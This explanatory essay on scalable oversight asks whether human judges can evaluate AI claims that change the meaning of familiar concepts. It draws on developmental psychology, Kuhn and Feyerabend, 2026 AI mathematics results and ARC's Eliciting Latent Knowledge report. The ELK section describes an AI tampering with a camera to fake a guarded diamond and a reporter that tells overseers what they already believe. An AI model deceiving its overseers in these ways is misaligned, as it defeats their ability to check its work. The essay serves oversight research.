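# Can human overseers evaluate AI-proposed theories that change the meaning of familiar concepts?

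## What overseers are asked to judge, and what it means for a concept to change

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for methods to help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not evaluate unaided. These methods run into difficulty when an AI system relies on a concept that its human overseer has only in an older form, or does not have at all. Suppose an AI system's report on a physics problem correctly states that two flashes of light happened at the same moment for one observer and at different moments for another, and that neither observer made a mistake. This would sound like a contradiction to an overseer who knows no relativity theory, because they assume that simultaneity depends only on the two flashes, when it also depends on how the observer is moving. Few people who make that assumption know they are making it, so telling the overseer to be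 more careful would not help much.

### Why oversight gets harder

Developers shape today's AI models partly by having people rate the models' outputs and then training the models towards what the raters preferred. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe evaluators as scoring the features they believe to be present. Each evaluator has a limited set of features, an "ontology", for describing what an AI system did. Lang and Forré recall an early case in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball, and sometimes gave good marks when the hand was merely in front of the ball. A second camera would have corrected this false belief, but another view can't add a feature that is missing from an evaluator's ontology.

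The alignment researcher Jan Leike observes in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that AI systems are taking on harder tasks, while people's ability to evaluate those tasks is not growing to match. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. The overseer's verdict can feed back into training, or determine whether people accept a claim or a company deploys a system.

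Debate is one of the two families of methods that matter most here. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate narrows until it reaches a statement that the judge can settle. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

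Decomposition instead breaks a question that is too hard for a person to answer alone into smaller ones. In the version proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the person chooses the smaller questions, has copies of an AI system answer them, and combines the answers. Training the system on the combined answers makes it a better assistant for the next round, so the person and the system together can take on harder questions.

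Neither method has become routine. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

Debate and decomposition both narrow a large question until a person can answer what is left. The mathematical theory behind debate models the judge as someone who would get each step right but lacks the computing time to work through them all. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI system's advantage will probably lie less in computation than in having learned facts about the universe that people have not. A difference in concepts is another kind of gap, and narrowing the question does not obviously close it. If the last small question is whether the two flashes were simultaneous, a judge with the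 old concept of simultaneity will get it wrong, however skilfully the debaters narrowed the dispute.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that current protocols assume a person can judge each piece clearly and correctly. Irving and colleagues, who invented the debate protocol, had already worried that sophisticated arguments would depend on concepts the judge cannot understand.

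### Words, concepts and reference

"Dog" and "chien" are two words for one concept. The concept is what English and French speakers have in common when they think about dogs, and its reference is the kind of thing it picks out in the world, in this case dogs. Two concepts can share a reference. For example, "the morning star" and "the evening star" both pick out Venus, and a person can have both concepts without ever learning this.

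The developmental psychologist Susan Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, calls concepts the units of thought and divides their content into reference and part of the concept's role in reasoning, meaning some of the inferences a person draws with it. If all of those inferences counted, every new belief about dogs would give a person a new concept of dog. The rest belong to what the person believes about the things the concept refers to. Carey treats drawing this line as a problem for psychologists, and Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, had already assumed that concepts differ by degrees. Some cases will therefore be borderline, and the clear ones lie at the far end of the scale.

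### New beliefs, new terms and restructured concepts

Most learning does not change the concepts a person already has. Someone who finds out that the last bus leaves at eleven has a new belief about buses but the same concept of a bus. Learning a new term can add concepts without changing existing ones. In an example of Carey's, a two-year-old who calls every dog "dog" has yet to distinguish collies from poodles. Learning those words gives the child new concepts, but "dog" keeps its meaning, since collies and poodles are both dogs. Chi, in *Three Types of Conceptual Change*, similarly distinguishes conceptual change from adding missing knowledge and filling gaps.

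In restructuring, an old concept falls out of use, sometimes because it splits into separate concepts. Carey's daughter Eliza, at about three years and eight months, found it funny that you can see statues even though they are not alive. Her grandfather was dead, and you could not see him. Carey explained that chairs are never alive and so cannot die, after which Eliza found tables and chairs puzzling too. On Carey's reading, Eliza had a single notion of "not alive" that did not distinguish being dead from being inanimate. Adults do not use that notion, even as a broader category that includes both.

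Other children show the same pattern as Eliza. When researchers ask preschoolers for examples of things that are not alive, the children name George Washington, monsters or a grandfather, but not tables.

Adult scientists have gone through the same kind of change. Carey and a colleague studied the seventeenth-century experimenters of the Academy of Florence, who used a single concept, "degree of heat," that sometimes behaved like temperature and sometimes like an amount of heat. If you pour a cup of water at 80 degrees Fahrenheit into a cup at 100, the amounts of heat add up, but the temperature settles at 90.

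Concepts also merge. In Carey's account, preschool children regard plants as inactive natural things, like rocks, and animals as something different. By about age ten, they have combined plants and animals into the concept of a living thing. A concept can also move to another category. Weight was once understood as a property of an object, like its shape. After Newton, it was understood as a relation between the object and whatever body attracts it, which is why a bag of flour weighs less on the Moon. Simultaneity changed in a similar way when physicists came to treat it as dependent on the observer's motion. When several such changes happen together in a set of connected concepts, Carey follows the philosopher Thomas Kuhn in calling the old and new systems incommensurable, meaning that their key terms can't be translated one for one.

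A strange remark is weak evidence that a concept has changed. Someone who wrongly believed that heat and temperature always rise together might use one in place of the other, and so write sentences much like the Florentines' while having both modern concepts. Carey argues that to tell the two cases apart, one has to work out what role the concept plays in the rest of the theory. An overseer who reads an odd statement from an AI system has the same problem and usually less time to solve it, because the overseer can't tell from the statement alone whether it is an error or a sign of a different concept.

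### Three kinds of AI claim

It helps to sort an AI system's claims by where the unfamiliar part lies.

A *familiar claim with unfamiliar support* is one that the overseer understands but whose justification they cannot follow. For example, the claim "This conference timetable has no clashes" might rest on a search through millions of arrangements, but the overseer still knows what a clash would look like.

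An *openly new claim* contains a term that the overseer has never seen. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics: the free functor from sets to groups is unique. Most people know that they do not know what a free functor is. But if both debaters agree that this functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, a judge with some basic mathematics can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy, and it should, because a judge who is only matching up words might miss a hidden flaw. The judge can at least tell from the unfamiliar terms that caution is needed.

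A *shifted claim*, such as the statement about the two flashes, uses familiar words whose meaning has changed. Carey describes a more everyday case. She had said in a talk that preschool children's concepts of *animal* and *baby* differ from those of adults, and Barbara Dosher, a doubtful listener, tested this on her four-year-old son. She asked him whether pigeons have baby pigeons. He said yes, and added that dogs have baby dogs and cats have baby cats. When she asked whether worms have baby worms, he thought for a long time and answered that worms have short worms. He understood a baby to be a small, helpless creature that needed bigger ones to look after it, and a small worm can do everything a large worm can.

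Shifted claims are the most likely to mislead without anyone noticing. The mother and son agreed about pigeons, dogs, cows and cats, and only discovered their disagreement because she thought of worms. An overseer who spot-checks a shifted claim on ordinary examples could pass it every time. People also tend not to suspect such differences. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected judgements of similarity and of features for a range of words, and estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinguishable variants of meaning in the population. Their participants wrongly believed that other people shared their own meanings. Most of that variation is presumably milder than the difference between what a Newtonian and a relativist mean by "simultaneous", but the same overconfidence applies to overseers.

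The harm can take two forms. An overseer may reject a true statement because it sounds absurd, as with the flashes, though the absurdity is visible and somebody may ask about it. Or the overseer may accept a statement on the wrong reading. A manager who hears that a new drug has a "significant" effect may approve it believing the effect is large, when the statistician meant only that it is unlikely to be due to chance, and nothing in the conversation prompts either of them to ask.

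Training may make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train AI systems on human approval, the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Reviewers are more likely to question an unknown word than a familiar one, so this training could favour claims that change a familiar word's meaning, even if the AI system has no intention to deceive. This is an inference from their argument, and nobody seems to have measured the effect.

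### Knowing, understanding and deciding

An overseer may need to know that a claim is true, to understand it, or to know what it implies for a decision. They can do one of these without the others.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person may accept a language model's claim based on checks alone. In their example, an organiser picks one of a timetable's requirements at random and compares the timetable with fixed records of speakers and rooms. If a timetable with *J* requirements has a clash, each check has at least a 1/*J* chance of exposing it, whatever the model replies. Passed checks therefore count as evidence, and the organiser can decide in advance how much risk of accepting a false claim to take, without knowing how the model built the timetable.

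Their proof, though, requires that the statement be definitely true or false and stay the same throughout the review. A shifted claim involves two statements from the start, the one that the AI system's reasoning supports and the one that the overseer took the claim to be. Checks on the second are no evidence for the first. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a related worry, that an exchange may verify the right statement and still steer the judge towards a chosen interpretation of the evidence.

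Bodkin and colleagues set a higher standard, arguing that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent auditors without AI help, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. If they cannot, development of that piece stops until they can. This standard is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' view because the two apply to different jobs. The organiser has one question about one timetable, while a research team has to repair its system later and notice when a result no longer applies, which is hard if the team has checked the work without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues do not ask for complete understanding, and for the inner workings of AI models they accept whatever level is usual in the industry.

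Deciding what to do takes more than knowing a fact or understanding it. A patient can know that a drug lowers blood pressure, and even understand how, without knowing whether to take it with another medicine. The most important decision in AI oversight is whether to deploy a new system. It requires what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate based on all the evidence of how likely the system is to be safe. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Each paper may be sound on its own, but if all ten assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, an overseer who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

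### Four answers

People disagree about whether overseers can meet these needs when an AI system's concepts differ from their own. One view is that people cannot evaluate a claim that their concepts cannot express, and that neither debate nor breaking the claim into smaller questions will change that. Another is that an interpreter can explain the new terms using ones both sides already share. A third is that people can test a theory without understanding it, because anyone can check whether its predictions and calculations are right. A fourth is that overseers can learn the new concepts, as physics students do.

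## Whether AI systems have yet proposed theories with new concepts

These four answers matter only to the extent that AI systems propose theories whose concepts their overseers lack. AI systems solved many famous problems in 2026, but where experts have worked through the results in detail, they have mostly found untried combinations of familiar ideas rather than new concepts.

### The quasi-Riemann proof

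The best-studied case is a proof in number theory that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026, produced by a model it had not released. The proof concerns the Riemann zeta function, which for many inputs *s* is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and which mathematicians extend to all complex numbers except 1. The inputs at which the function equals zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians completely understand some of these zeros, and all the others have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that this real part is always 1/2.

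*Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* (2026) defines a quasi-Riemann hypothesis as the statement that no zero has a real part above 1 − τ, for some fixed τ greater than 0 and at most 1/2. Setting τ = 1/2 gives the full hypothesis. Nobody had proved it for any τ until October, when OpenAI's model proved it for τ = 1/8, which means that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Ignoring smaller factors, the standard estimate of the number of primes below 10¹⁶ can now be wrong by at most about 10¹⁴. The full hypothesis would lower that to about 10⁸. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

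The proof ran to 199 pages, and OpenAI supplied a version in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. Antipov (2026) reports in the Russian news article *Модель OpenAI нашла лазейку в гипотезе Римана, которую математики упускали годами* that number theorists concentrated on a second manuscript of 49 pages, which proves a weaker bound of 11/12 but is much easier to read. Several of them independently reconstructed the main argument. One write-up is about half a page long, and others are seven to thirteen pages.

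*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of part of OpenAI's release, outlines the longer proof. It starts with a sum in which a whole number made of distinct primes counts as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and a number with a repeated prime factor counts as 0. If the positive and negative terms cancel well enough, the zeta function cannot have zeros far to the right. The model multiplied the terms by *sextic residue symbols*, which record whether one number leaves the same remainder as a sixth power when divided by another. A standard transformation turned the result into an expression in cubic Gauss sums, which are classical objects in number theory. A theory from the 1970s then linked these to a simpler family, based on squares, whose terms mathematicians already knew to cancel well on average.

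Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis connected old concepts and needed no new ones, although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would. Alexander Dunn, who developed some of the techniques it uses with Radziwiłł, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas." The two had been working on a different problem, and Dunn told Georgia Tech, in *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, that he hadn't expected to see their tools in the proof. They are well placed to notice an unfamiliar concept in it. The way the proof combines known ideas may still be new, and Xie classifies it as a combination that leans towards being new.

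So a problem's difficulty doesn't reliably show whether its solution will contain a concept that people lack. An AI system can get well ahead of the experts using only ideas the experts already had. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which followed in November, may yet prove to contain such a concept, since mathematicians had a checked proof before they understood it. The number theorist Persiflage (2026) wrote in a blog post, *Initial Thoughts on RH*, that "now the work on RH can begin."

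### Recombining ideas and inventing frameworks

*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an August essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, says that nobody had yet seen an AI system develop "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem. Noam Brown of OpenAI said much the same about the company's Astra model that month, in a remark quoted by the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The essay sorts the AI results of the preceding months into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. In May, for example, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It used ideas from algebraic number theory, a field whose experts had no particular reason to work on the problem. Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, also reported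 that the tools were not novel.

The October release was a much larger test of this view. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Xie examined 38 of the most prominent problems for new "instruments", meaning objects, inequalities or ways of building a proof, and found many. One proof, about clouds of charged particles moving at close to the speed of light, uses what Xie calls a "signed momentum increment". The proof limits the total push a particle receives over a short interval, instead of the force on it at every moment. However, Xie found no new foundational theory and no new kind of object comparable to perfectoid spaces, which opened up an area of research when Peter Scholze introduced them.

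Xie's verdicts on novelty are provisional. An AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, made the first assessments, and some rest on incomplete searches of earlier work. The signed momentum increment resembles something in a 2025 paper that the manuscript never cites, although the published summary of the model's reasoning cites it six times. Missing earlier work like this would make the instruments look newer than they are. Xie may also have missed a foundational theory, since the survey leaves out more than 300 problems, but one would probably have been hard to overlook in the 38 that Xie examined. The essay's main claim therefore still held after October, but its remark that AI models are nowhere near as capable as experienced mathematicians now looks less accurate.

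Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, makes the stronger claim that current language models cannot invent a framework in physics at all. *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, uses general relativity as a test case and distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction extracts a rule from many examples, deduction works out what follows from given rules, and abduction proposes a new cause or rule to explain something surprising. Abduction is the "jump" that Zahavy thinks language models cannot make.

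Zahavy argues that neither induction nor deduction could have led Einstein to general relativity. Induction would have failed because Newton's theory of gravity left almost nothing to correct. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any to reduce. Deduction would have failed because it needs axioms to start from, and physicists lacked them. In Zahavy's account, Einstein found the axioms by imagining physical experiences. A person falling from a roof feels no gravity. In a lift accelerating through empty space, dropped objects appear to fall just as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Language models have no such experience to draw on, so Zahavy suggests giving AI systems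 simulated worlds to act in.

The weakest part of Zahavy's argument is the inference from Einstein's imagination to what language models cannot do. Zahavy did not test any model, and the evidence that Einstein thought without words is Einstein's own recollection. Einstein was also responding to a conflict between existing theories. Newton's gravity acted at a distance, whereas electromagnetism worked through fields, and he found this division unacceptable. Zahavy grants that an AI system searching for inconsistencies could plausibly notice such a conflict, but considers it a separate problem to find the right axioms to resolve it.

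The results of autumn 2026 do not settle whether AI systems have proposed theories with new concepts. Most are proofs, and Zahavy expected language models to do well at deduction. The paper also limits its proposal to the physical sciences.

### Systems that look for physical concepts

Some researchers have built systems to find physical laws or concepts in data. Zahavy cites the "AI Physicist" of Wu and Tegmark (2019), which rediscovered conservation laws from simulated motion. In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) describe a system organised around concepts that starts with no knowledge of physics, which they tested on Newtonian mechanics. Newtonian mechanics is a natural first test because researchers can recognise a correct result, but a system that succeeds there arrives at concepts physicists already have.

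Zahavy cites work by Vafa and colleagues showing that a model without the right built-in assumptions may fit its data well but miss the structure behind them. Overseers therefore cannot conclude from good predictions alone that a model has found a useful new concept. A model can also have concepts that people lack without stating a theory. Researchers extracted such chess concepts from the game-playing program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

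Theoretical physicists now use general-purpose models every day, mostly to calculate. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test in which Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected 50 unpublished problems, each about a day's work for a leading physicist. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to solve nearly 90% of them. When the organisers showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it instead identified subtle errors in the human solutions, and its final score was 49 out of 50. The graders had rejected correct answers, but they could confirm the errors because they knew how to check the calculations.

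Raju said that the test had reached the limit of "well-defined calculations that people can do" and that only open research remains. Kagan-Kans notes that the biggest questions in that research are so open that it is unclear how quickly AI can help. Physics also depends on experiments, which are infeasible in some areas. For example, the effects that would distinguish rival theories of quantum gravity are mostly far too small to measure, so an AI system could propose such theories much faster than anyone could test them.

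### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test of whether an AI system can produce a new theory. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 in *"It's Soon"*. Today's models have been trained on many explanations of the theory, so a correct account from one of them is little evidence that it could have derived the theory itself. A model with a strict cut-off date could not repeat the answer, as long as no later text had slipped into its training data.

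The cut-off date affects what a pass would mean. In Zahavy's history, Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity in 1907. A model trained on everything up to 1911 could have read about both, so it would start with much of the jump that Zahavy considers the hard part. A 1904 cut-off would be a much harder test. The 1911 model would still have to find the mathematics of curved spaces, which Einstein turned to in 1912 with Marcel Grossmann's help. The two then came close to the right equations but gave them up because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. Correcting this took until November 1915. Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly manage that last stretch if given Einstein's assumptions.

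Even with the 1911 date, a model that passed would have changed the concept of gravity from a force to an effect of the shape of spacetime. But the test would show little about oversight, because the graders would already know general relativity and could recognise it even in an awkward form. An overseer who receives a new theory has no known answer to compare it with.

### Which kinds of claim have appeared

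Most of the documented cases, including Raju's calculations and the quasi-Riemann proof, offer unfamiliar support for familiar claims. Number theorists knew what a zero with a real part above 7/8 would be long before anyone could rule one out. They could also use the result immediately. For example, *Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* improves one of its own theorems by replacing a weaker ingredient with a quasi-Riemann result.

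Openly new claims exist on a small scale. The term "signed momentum increment" is new to most readers, but a sentence or two of ordinary physics can explain it. Other instruments in Xie's survey need far more background, though they too are built from objects that specialists already know.

None of these cases is a shifted claim in the full sense, where a new theory changes what a familiar word means. The closest is a group of manuscripts in the October release about whether a fluid can act as a computer. The fluid obeys the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, but an outside force acts on it. Xie explains that the construction first chooses the flow and then defines this force as whatever makes the equations hold. No concept has changed, but a reader who overlooks the force, perhaps picturing water left to itself, will accept the statement in the wrong sense,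 as with a shifted claim.

The lack of clear examples is only weak evidence that AI systems do not make shifted claims, since such claims are easy to miss. Most of the evidence also comes from mathematics, where authors write out their definitions and readers can compare them with the usual ones. A word like "mass" in physics, or "goal" in AI safety research, gets much of its meaning from the theory around it, so its meaning could change without anyone writing a new definition.

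## The view that judges cannot evaluate what their concepts cannot express

If a word like "mass" or "goal" gets its meaning from the theory around it, an overseer who knows only the old theory may be unable to express what an AI system is claiming. Pessimists about oversight conclude that such an overseer cannot judge the claim, because nobody can weigh evidence for a statement they cannot express. In their view, debate and decomposition would not help, since both have to use terms the overseer already has. This view draws support from the philosophy of science and from research on how AI systems model the world.

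### Terms that people learn together

In 1962 Kuhn used "incommensurability" loosely, for everything that changes in a scientific revolution, including which problems scientists consider worth solving. He narrowed the term over the next three decades, and McDonough (2003) describes how he came to attribute incommensurability to kind terms, which are words for sorts of thing, such as "dog", "gold" or "planet". Philosophers call the narrower version *taxonomic incommensurability* because it concerns how a theory sorts things into kinds.

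People learn kind terms in groups. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, nobody can master "liquid" without also mastering "solid" and "gas". People learn other terms together with laws of nature, and Kuhn's *Dubbing and Redubbing* gives "force", "mass" and "weight" as examples. Children and followers of Aristotle think that a thrown stone is moving under a force and that a falling stone is not. For Newton, both stones are moving under a force, and the only force-free motion is in a straight line at constant speed. Nobody can see such motion directly except in interplanetary space, so most students learn this part of the meaning of "force" from Newton's first law, which describes it.

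"Mass" works in a similar way. A teacher may introduce it with Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration), so that students measure a body's mass by how it accelerates under a known force. They can then discover the law of gravity by observation. Another teacher may start from the law of gravity and leave the second law for students to discover. Students from the two classes will agree about every ordinary case. But suppose the Moon's orbit stopped fitting the theory. The first group could consider changing the law of gravity, but would find it hard to give up the second law without giving up what they mean by "mass". The second group would be in the opposite position. Kuhn argues that if both laws had to change at once, no one could state the revision in the existing vocabulary.

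### Why Ptolemy's vocabulary has no room for Copernicus's claim

Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, adds his *no-overlap principle*, the rule that two kinds cannot share members unless one contains the other. Dogs and mammals can share members because every dog is a mammal, but no dog is also a cat. When naturalists came across the platypus, which lays eggs and suckles its young, they had to change what counted as a mammal rather than simply add a word for the new animal.

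This rule is too strong if it applies to all nouns, since many teachers are also parents. It is more plausible for kinds that compete within a single scientific classification. Someone who put an object into two such kinds would expect it to obey two sets of laws, and would have incompatible expectations wherever the laws disagreed.

A revolution, in Kuhn's later sense, moves objects from one competing kind to another. Ptolemy placed the Earth at rest in the centre, with the planets travelling around it. Copernicus put the Sun in the centre, and the word "planet" came to cover a different set of bodies.

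| Body | For Ptolemy | After Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | planet | planet |
| Sun | planet | star |
| Moon | planet | satellite of a planet |
| Earth | the fixed centre | planet |

Suppose a judge with Ptolemy's concepts hears that planets orbit the Sun. To this judge, "planets" include the Sun and the Moon but not the Earth, so the statement implies that the Sun orbits itself. The judge will rightly reject the statement as they understand it, without having considered what Copernicus meant.

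The judge might try adding a second word, "planet-C", for Copernicus's planets. The old and new kinds would share five members, but the old kind would also include the Sun and the Moon, and the new kind would also include the Earth. Neither kind contains the other, so the no-overlap principle forbids having both. In practice, the judge would expect Mars to circle the Earth because it is a planet, and to circle the Sun because it is a planet-C. Kuhn concludes that the judge has to replace the old concept rather than add to it.

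Listing the planets by name only partly avoids the problem. A Ptolemaic astronomer could understand every word of "Mercury, Venus, the Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn travel around the Sun", and would think it false. Kuhn discusses a similar case in everyday language, "the cat sat on the mat". French has several words for floor coverings, including "tapis" and "paillasson", but none that matches "mat". Some French sentence will fit any particular cat and mat, but no single French sentence is true in exactly the same situations as the English one. In the same way, the list names six bodies but not the kind they belong to, so it leaves out Uranus, discovered in 1781, which the Copernican statement covers. Defining "planet-C" as "whatever orbits the Sun" would include Uranus, but it would also make the statement true by definition, so no observation could count against it.

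How much this loss matters depends on what the judge has to decide. The list is enough for someone who only wants to know where Mars will be next spring. Mizrahi, in *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis*, argues against Kuhn that a change in what a kind term refers to does not by itself make two theories taxonomically incommensurable, and that some episodes in the history of science count against the thesis. Kuhn can answer the first objection only by relying on the no-overlap principle, which is probably the least secure step in his argument.

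Kuhn's account is most worrying for oversight when the old and new vocabularies use the same word in different senses. He divides the evaluation of a statement into two steps. The first settles whether the statement is a candidate for being true or false, which depends on the vocabulary, and the second asks whether the evidence supports it. An overseer who reads a word in its old sense when the AI's theory uses it in a new one makes a mistake at the first step, and weighing the evidence carefully at the second cannot correct it.

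### Predictions that cannot contradict each other

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend also introduced a version of incommensurability in 1962, though *The Demise of the Incommensurability Thesis* notes that he and Kuhn used the word somewhat differently. Feyerabend's version concerns logic. In the textbook picture, scientists refute a theory by deducing a prediction from it and then observing the opposite. But a prediction *p* and an observation *not-p* contradict each other only if *p* means the same thing in both.

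Feyerabend argues in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* that even the plainest observation words take their meaning from the theory behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the sentence "The ball fell down". A follower of Aristotle means that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, while a Newtonian means that gravity pulled it towards the Earth's centre of mass. On Feyerabend's view, if one theory predicts "The ball fell down" and the other predicts "The ball did not fall down", neither prediction denies what the other asserts, even though they appear to contradict each other. He called such theories *deductively disjoint*, meaning that the predictions of one can neither follow from nor logically conflict with those of the other.

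If Feyerabend is right, a judge who tries to settle a debate by catching one side in a contradiction may be misled. Two AI debaters who seem to contradict each other might both be right, and two who seem to agree might be making different claims.

Most people will find this version too strong. Both physicists can see whether the ball hit the floor. They mean different things by "fell" only if the word's meaning depends partly on the whole of each theory, and by that standard people with different beliefs would hardly ever mean the same thing by any word. Feyerabend limited this problem by applying the idea only to theories as general as Newton's mechanics or relativity. He did not count the move from Ptolemy to Copernicus as incommensurability.

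Feyerabend's examples do show what an overseer could lose by insisting on familiar terms. He points out that physicists could not formulate the law of inertia using Aristotle's theory of change, with its potential and actual properties, so Galileo could not have stated the new physics with those concepts alone. If developers required AI systems to explain everything in their overseers' present vocabulary, they might shut out the theories from which overseers would learn the most.

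### Two models of the same world

The argument from AI alignment does not depend on a theory of meaning. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that runs a vault to protect a diamond. The owner can see the room through a camera but cannot follow the system's more complicated manoeuvres. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Swapping the diamond for a convincing fake would look as good as protecting it, so the owner wants to be able to ask the system whether the diamond is still there.

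Defining an honest answer is harder than it seems. A simple model of the world has three parts: *states*, which are the ways things might be; *dynamics*, which determine how likely each state is and what tends to follow it; and *observations*, which are what each state would look like on camera. The owner and the AI system watch the same video, so they have the same observations, but they may divide the world into different states. In an example from the report, the owner thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, whereas the system tracks what is at every point in space.

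"The diamond is in the vault" is true in some of the owner's states and false in others, but it isn't defined for the system's states. The instruction to answer the owner's question honestly therefore has no definite meaning until somebody supplies a map from the system's states to the owner's. The map is easy to describe here because it only has to match the diamond's coordinates to whichever of the owner's places contains them. Such maps are not easy to describe in general, and ARC describes learning one as the core difficulty that the report discusses.

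When a concept has changed, there may be no single correct way to translate the new concepts into the old one. The Florentine experimenters had one concept, "degree of heat", for both temperature and amount of heat. Suppose one of them asked an AI system whether a cup or a jug of water, both at 80 degrees, had the greater degree of heat. The temperatures are equal but the jug holds more heat, so "neither" and "the jug" are both defensible answers, and either could mislead. The system would do better to reply that the question combines two quantities, but it would then have to teach the experimenter to distinguish them before it could answer.

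### Why the judge's approval cannot pick out the honest system

In the vault, the owner could train a second component, which the report calls a reporter, to answer questions using what the system has worked out. Training needs examples with correct answers, and people can supply those only for situations they understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. A *direct translator* applies the map to report what the system's model implies about the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

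Suppose the owner thinks there is a 90% chance that the diamond is safe, a 9% chance that someone has stolen it in plain view, and a 1% chance that someone has stolen it and faked the picture. If the video shows a diamond, that rules out an open theft. The chance that the diamond is safe is then 90 in 91, or about 99%, so the owner will say that it is. The AI system also distinguishes three states, but it represents them in terms of atoms and electrical signals. The table shows how the two reporters answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

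| The system's state | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: crystal on the pedestal, signal normal | a diamond | yes | yes |
| B: crystal elsewhere, signal normal | an empty pedestal | no | no |
| C: crystal elsewhere, signal altered | a diamond | no | yes |

People can label examples of A and B with confidence. Both reporters answer all of them correctly, so training on them does not favour either one. The reporters give different answers only in C, where the owner is mistaken. Adding examples of C that the owner labelled from the video would make matters worse, because the owner would mark "yes" as correct and the training would penalise the direct translator. Approval rewards answers that match what the judge believes, even where those beliefs are false.

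Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and find a way for each to fail. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the examples with what really happened. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but one that imitates the best reasoning any person could do from the video would still pass. People could use AI assistants to learn more about how the vault works, but a reporter that imitates these better-informed people would still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody had learned. In the most extreme remedy, people adopt whichever model of the world makes the best predictions. That model might not include the concepts "diamond" or "robber", in which case people could predict the video perfectly and still be unable to answer their original question.

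Another approach is to favour simpler reporters. A human simulator needs a large model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only the map. However, the map may grow as the AI system's model becomes more detailed, and the model of human reasoning does not, so the simulator could eventually be simpler. ARC's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict, or more sensitive to changes in the system's internal state. That also fails, because a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would think possible.

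ARC looks for methods that work in the worst case and rejects a proposal as soon as someone describes a plausible situation in which it would fail. These counterexamples therefore show that the judge's approval does not guarantee a direct translator, but not that training usually produces a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one training would find. They also suggest that people shown the right map might recognise it quickly because everything would "click into place", though they want an account of how people could tell that it was right.

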